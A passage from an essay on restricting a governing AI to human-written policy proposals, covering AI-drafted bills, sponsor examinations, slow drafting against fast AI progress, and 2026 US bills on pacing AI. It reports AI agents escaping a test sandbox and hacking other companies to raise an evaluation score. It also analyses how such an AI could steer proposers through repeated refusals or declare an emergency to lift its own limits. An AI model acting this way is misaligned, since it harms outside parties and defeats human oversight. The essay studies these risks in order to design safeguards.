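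### Disclosure and drafting records

Sponsors could instead declare who or what wrote a proposal. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organization of parliaments, advises labeling AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. The British and Swedish texts contained no disclosures, which shows how little voluntary guidelines achieve. Sponsors have even less reason to disclose AI use if a label might lose them votes or put their proposal under stricter rules, like those for openly labeled AI options.

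A simple label disclosing AI use would also be uninformative if most offices used AI for something. It would be more useful for sponsors to say whose idea the policy was, which alternatives an AI suggested and which model they used. Naming the model matters most for safety. If officials learn that 12 of 20 sponsors used the same model, they can check whether the governing AI shares that model's errors.

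Drafting logs, which store people's questions to a chatbot and its answers, would be harder to fake and would not depend on anyone's memory. A legislature could keep them automatically for the tools it provides, such as the 6,000 Microsoft Copilot licenses the US House bought. But only about half of those licenses are in use, some aides use personal accounts, and outside groups write bills before Congress sees them. Logs would therefore be good evidence of the AI help they recorded, but they could not rule out other AI help.

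Spot checks would give sponsors some reason to be honest about AI drafting. Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced unannounced checks for her staff. If officials audited 5 percent of proposals, a sponsor who hid AI drafting in 20 proposals would have a 64 percent chance of having at least one of them audited, though the audit might find nothing.

### Questioning the sponsor

A government could test whether a sponsor understands a proposal instead of asking who wrote it. The sponsor would answer examiners' questions in public, without help from aides or AI. The examiners might ask who would lose money, what would happen if a certain clause were removed, and which alternatives the sponsor had rejected.

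Academic research has a similar problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI but requires a video of an author explaining the work for each 2027 submission. Its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Even with the video requirement, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in earlier years. A recorded video is also a weaker test than live questions, because the author can rehearse or read from a script.

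Sponsors may need such a test. About half of the legislators interviewed for the model-bill investigation did not know they were sponsoring model legislation. Sources told Politico that congressional staff learn less about an issue when AI writes the bill. Reading an AI's summary may not make up for this. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that under 3 percent of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met its accuracy standards, according to Legis1.

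At half an hour per bill, examining the sponsors of all 10,564 bills introduced in the last full Congress would take one panel more than two and a half years of full-time work. Examining only the sponsor of the policy that the governing AI picks would take far less time. If the status quo stays in force when that sponsor fails the examination, no other proposal becomes more likely to win, so Taylor's bound still holds.

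The examination would favor fluent speakers over shy ones with equally good plans, and it would give the examiners some power over the agenda. There seems to be no evidence yet on how accurately such a test separates sponsors who understand a policy from those who have prepared well for questions. A sponsor can also understand every clause and still miss the harm that the chatbot missed.

### Whether a human sponsor is enough

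Some people would accept any proposal that a person is willing to sponsor. Legislators have always used text written by others, including staff, lobbyists and other states. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. It would be hard to justify, on grounds of accountability, accepting a lobbyist's model bill that its sponsor hadn't read while rejecting an AI draft that its sponsor had studied for a month.

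AI also helps people who could not otherwise write a usable proposal. South Dakota's legislators have no full-time staff. Hult reports that state senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states handle suicide threats, and used AI summaries to find the relevant laws in time. Another South Dakota legislator, a lawyer who rarely deals with property tax, used Grok to fit a bill into the state's tax system, though a committee rejected the bill. AI could also make legislators with few staff less dependent on lobbyists' model bills, but lobbyists have the same tools and more time to use them.

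The argument is persuasive about who has the right to propose policies, but it doesn't address shared errors. A sponsor's signature makes a policy legitimate but doesn't add any knowledge that the drafting model lacked. If a few similar models draft most proposals, choosing among those proposals offers little of the protection that relying on people was meant to provide.

A government could therefore allow AI help, require sponsors to explain their proposals and name the models they used, and still reserve part of the menu for people working without AI, such as citizens' assemblies or officials who know the problem first-hand. A coin flip could decide whether the governing AI chooses from the AI-assisted proposals or the others. In the example with five flawed plans, this would cut the chance of picking a flawed plan from 100% to 50%. Good AI-assisted plans would also be half as likely to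 be chosen, and the reserved part would be hard to keep free of AI, since assembly members can ask a chatbot at home between meetings.

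## What human menus leave out when AI changes society quickly

A governing AI that can only choose among human proposals depends on people writing them in time. If AI changes work or crime within months, the proposed policies may address last year's problems, and the governing AI would still have to choose from them.

Suppose AI takes over most office work in a region within a year. Compared with the status quo, the best policy on the menu is worth 20 points, but a policy worth 70 points is missing. The region loses 50 points no matter why the better policy is missing, but the remedy depends on the reason.

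1. Nobody has recognized the problem. Firms lay off few people but stop hiring young ones, so the layoff figures barely move and nobody thinks about those who never get a first job.
2. People have recognized the problem, but nobody has drafted an answer. Officials know that young people can't find work and have no plan that fits.
3. Someone has drafted an answer, but no proposer will sponsor it. Economists publish a detailed plan, and every party avoids it because it would anger donors or older workers.

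### How ideas reach the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why ideas often go years without serious consideration. In his account, three processes run largely independently. Events and statistics draw attention to a problem, specialists draft possible answers, and elections and public moods change what politicians will support. An idea has its best chance during a "policy window," a short period when all three favor it.

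Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs put their own time, money or reputation behind an idea and try to have a draft ready when a policy window opens. They may have written the draft for a different problem. Advocates often present a favorite policy as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong, so a menu that fills quickly after a crisis may contain mostly old ideas.

Each coverage gap comes from a failure in one of Kingdon's processes, and a governing AI would mainly change the political one. A proposal would no longer need a majority, because a single sponsor could put it on the menu at any time. But sponsors would still have to consider voters, parties and donors, and people would notice problems and draft answers no faster than before. Kingdon studied health and transportation policy in Washington in the 1970s. Someone who missed one window then could often wait for the next without the problem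 changing much. Problems caused by AI may change more during the wait.

### How far AI could advance while people draft a bill

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

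If people need 18 months to get from noticing a problem to finishing a bill, AI models' time horizon doubles five times in that period. Models that could handle 27-hour tasks at the start would handle 864-hour tasks by the end, or about five months of full-time work. The drafters would have studied a much weaker technology than the one their bill had to govern.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the factor between about 23 and 47.

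It is less clear what task horizons imply for the rest of society. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, drafters have more time than the factor of 32 suggests.

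William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. Even if that took ten years, society would go through 15 years' worth of change during an 18-month drafting process. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

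### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

In 2026, Americans had to find policies for a fast-moving problem, whether and how to slow the development of the most advanced AI. No AI chose among their proposals, but the case gives some idea of how quickly people can come up with policies to choose from.

Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people had suggested pausing or slowing AI as early as 2023. He thinks the idea made little sense then, because models were too weak for developers to learn much from studying them in the extra time.

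A break-in by OpenAI's agents changed many minds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on July 21, OpenAI revealed that the agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. On July 28, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

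The letter's signatories had recognized a problem but had no policy to offer. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* notes that the letter was only one sentence long. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary.

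Eight days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the first drafts, several ideas for domestic regulation, in *How to pace the US frontier*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group outside the AI companies. They had spent most of a week on the ideas, which they called tentative, and hoped to have a better-tested proposal in a few months. As private citizens, they also needed a member of Congress to introduce any bill.

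In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He also proposed that democratic countries coordinate on limits to the rate of AI progress and then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He noted that some coordination between companies faces legal obstacles and needs government support.

His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on November 30 and calls itself "an early outline" of possible legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its five elements:

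- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally
- mandatory testing, with government power to block dangerous models
- evaluators embedded in every frontier company
- a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement
- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

Members of Congress had already introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. But bipartisan safety talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026)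 reports that in October a leading Democrat on the issue released principles for Congress to follow.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identify the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House, released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would let a federal AI center limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. The commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

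The table shows how much task horizons would grow during each delay if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Event | Time since OpenAI's disclosure | Growth in task horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter asks for tools to slow AI | 1 week | 1.05 times |
| Lifland and colleagues publish tentative ideas | 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
| First draft bill on pacing | 4.5 months | 2.4 times |
| Most of that bill in force, if Congress had passed it at once | 22.5 months | 76 times |

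A governing AI could have enacted the draft bill on the day it appeared, without waiting for votes or risking a presidential veto. It could not have acted during the 4.5 months before that, because there was no bill to choose. By this count, limiting the AI to human proposals accounts for a factor of about 2.4. The bill itself sets the 18-month wait, and another sponsor could propose a version with a shorter one.

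The delay looks worse if we count from 2023, when the idea was already public. More than three years passed before anyone in Congress drafted a bill on it. Most of that time was before the break-in, when the problem still seemed remote to most politicians.

### Whether people came up with options in time

Supporters of human menus can take some encouragement from Congress, which by early December had three serious bills that differed in substance. Hashim and colleagues explain that the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The proposals had also changed over time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have suspended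 state AI laws for three years, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

Critics can reply that the options came late, many of them from interested parties. Everyone who signed the July letter worked for a company building advanced AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt practices it already follows. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at an AI company would stay independent, because they would eventually apply for jobs there if its staff earned five times as much for similar work.

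Anthropic also wrote its own bill and circulated it to lawmakers, and the bill leaked in October. A company that the law would regulate therefore had a bill ready about six weeks before anyone in Congress published one on pacing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

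Some of what Amodei proposes would slow Anthropic down. Stanton reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it help improve later ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. Companies that build AI also know things about it that legislators don't, so their proposals can be useful even when they are self-interested.

The menu depended heavily on the month. In mid-September, many of the best-known ideas on pacing had come from companies and their employees. By December, elected officials had drafted three substantial alternatives. A governing AI that had to act in September would have had fewer options, and the proposers would have had fewer rivals. The status quo was also getting worse, which lets proposers ask for more.

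People probably responded faster than usual in this case, because the break-in was sudden and easy to understand, and the midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. These events opened what Kingdon called a policy window, which a slow decline in hiring might never do.

### Filling the gaps without handing over authorship

The table lists several ways to fill coverage gaps, ordered from least to most by how much of the policy writing they return to the AI.

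| Remedy | What the AI contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A standing citizens' assembly | Nothing | Deliberation takes months |
| Contingency plans that people write in advance | Nothing | The authors have to foresee the problem |
| An announcement that no option is good enough | A yes or no | Repeated refusals can steer proposers |
| A published problem and a call for proposals | The question, and perhaps the criteria | A detailed call can dictate the answer |
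| Temporary emergency powers | The policy itself | The restriction disappears while they last |

A standing assembly could draft answers to new problems and sponsor plans that every party avoids. The French climate convention took nine months to approve its measures. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow almost sixfold in that time. A permanent body would already have members and staff, so it could start work on a new problem within days. It could also save months of writing by adopting drafts from outside groups such as the AI Futures Project.

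A contingency plan is even faster, if someone has already written the right one. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that without advance groundwork, governments and companies won't be able to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. But a plan written 18 months early has the same problem as a bill that takes 18 months, because its writers have to imagine AI with a task horizon 32 times as long as that of the AI they have now.

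Lifland and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Before the July letter, they had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed plan in which countries coordinate before any of them passes serious domestic rules. By August they thought it might be better to start with domestic rules, which the plan did not provide. They wrote new proposals in under a week, presumably with help from the earlier work. General principles stay relevant for longer than detailed plans, but an AI cannot enact them. For example, Bostrom and colleagues set out in 2020 what policy on far-superhuman AI should give extra weight to, but left the concrete options to later work.

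If the AI can declare that no option is good enough, it could lead people to the policy it wants by refusing often enough. People would still write every proposal, but each refusal would give them information about what the AI prefers. If they could repeatedly split the possible policies in half and learn which half the AI preferred, ten answers would be enough to pick out one policy from 1,024. Limiting the number of refusals for each problem would reduce this risk. Each refusal also leaves the status quo in force, which is harmful when conditions are getting worse.

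A call for proposals is the most useful remedy when nobody has recognized the problem. An AI that follows hiring data might notice the missing first jobs long before officials do. But the wording of the call strongly affects what people propose. A request to reduce unemployment claims will attract different proposals from a request to help people under 25 find work. If the call also sets the budget, the target group and the rate of subsidy, people have little left to decide.

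A government could therefore let the AI describe a harm and the evidence for it, and have an assembly write the call for proposals. People would also need the right to raise problems themselves, because if the AI's score doesn't count a harm, the AI would have no reason to ask for proposals about it.

Emergency powers give the most policy writing back to the AI. Suppose the AI could enact its own policies for 60 days while people drafted alternatives. If drafting took 4.5 months, as it did in 2026, the government would have to renew the powers twice or leave the problem without a policy. The AI's emergency policy also should not become the status quo against which the AI compares human proposals. The AI would have chosen that policy for its high score, so few proposals would beat it.

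The emergency halts in the SAFE AI Act let a human official stop something quickly but not design a replacement. A governing AI could have a similarly narrow power to choose from a short list of temporary stops that people had written in advance, such as suspending a type of financial trade for a week. Someone other than the AI should decide when an emergency exists, since the AI could otherwise remove its own restriction by declaring one. Even a temporary stop can do harm, for example if the AI froze a benefits system and left people without money for food.

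### Familiar policies in new conditions

A menu that looks complete can still be dangerous, because old proposals may become unsafe when conditions change. Suppose a government lets people confirm their identity by video call when they claim a benefit. This works well for years, until AI can convincingly fake a face and voice. Criminals can then use the same policy to claim money in thousands of other people's names.

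This also weakens the quantilizer's safety bound. Suppose a menu has 20 equally weighted proposals, each with a hidden harm of 1. With q at 0.25, the expected harm is at most 4. If five proposals rely on video calls and the hidden harm of each rises to 40, the average rises to 10.75 and the bound to 43. An AI that scored policies by their past results might still rank those five at the top, and it would then always choose one of them.

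Much of the case for human proposals depends on experience, which goes out of date when AI changes society quickly. Lindblom's approach of changing policy in small steps offers less protection when conditions change, because even an unchanged policy can have very different results. An official's unwritten knowledge of which offices can carry out a rule is also less useful if AI does half the work in those offices.

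AI-written policies would not necessarily be safer, because the AI would also have learned mostly from the past. It might update faster once new data arrived, but its scores are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Such conditions are therefore more a reason to distrust old proposals than to trust new ones written by the AI.

Sponsors could make old proposals safer by listing the facts each one depends on, for example that faking a video call costs more than the benefit is worth. Officials would check these facts regularly and take a proposal off the menu if any stopped being true, but they would miss any assumption the sponsor didn't think to list. Expiry dates would catch some of those, but as with zero-base budgeting, they give power to whoever writes the renewals.

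The checks would also have to be frequent. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so an annual review could approve a policy in January that was unsafe by summer. It would make more sense to review a policy whenever tests show that AI can now do something the policy's drafters assumed it couldn't.
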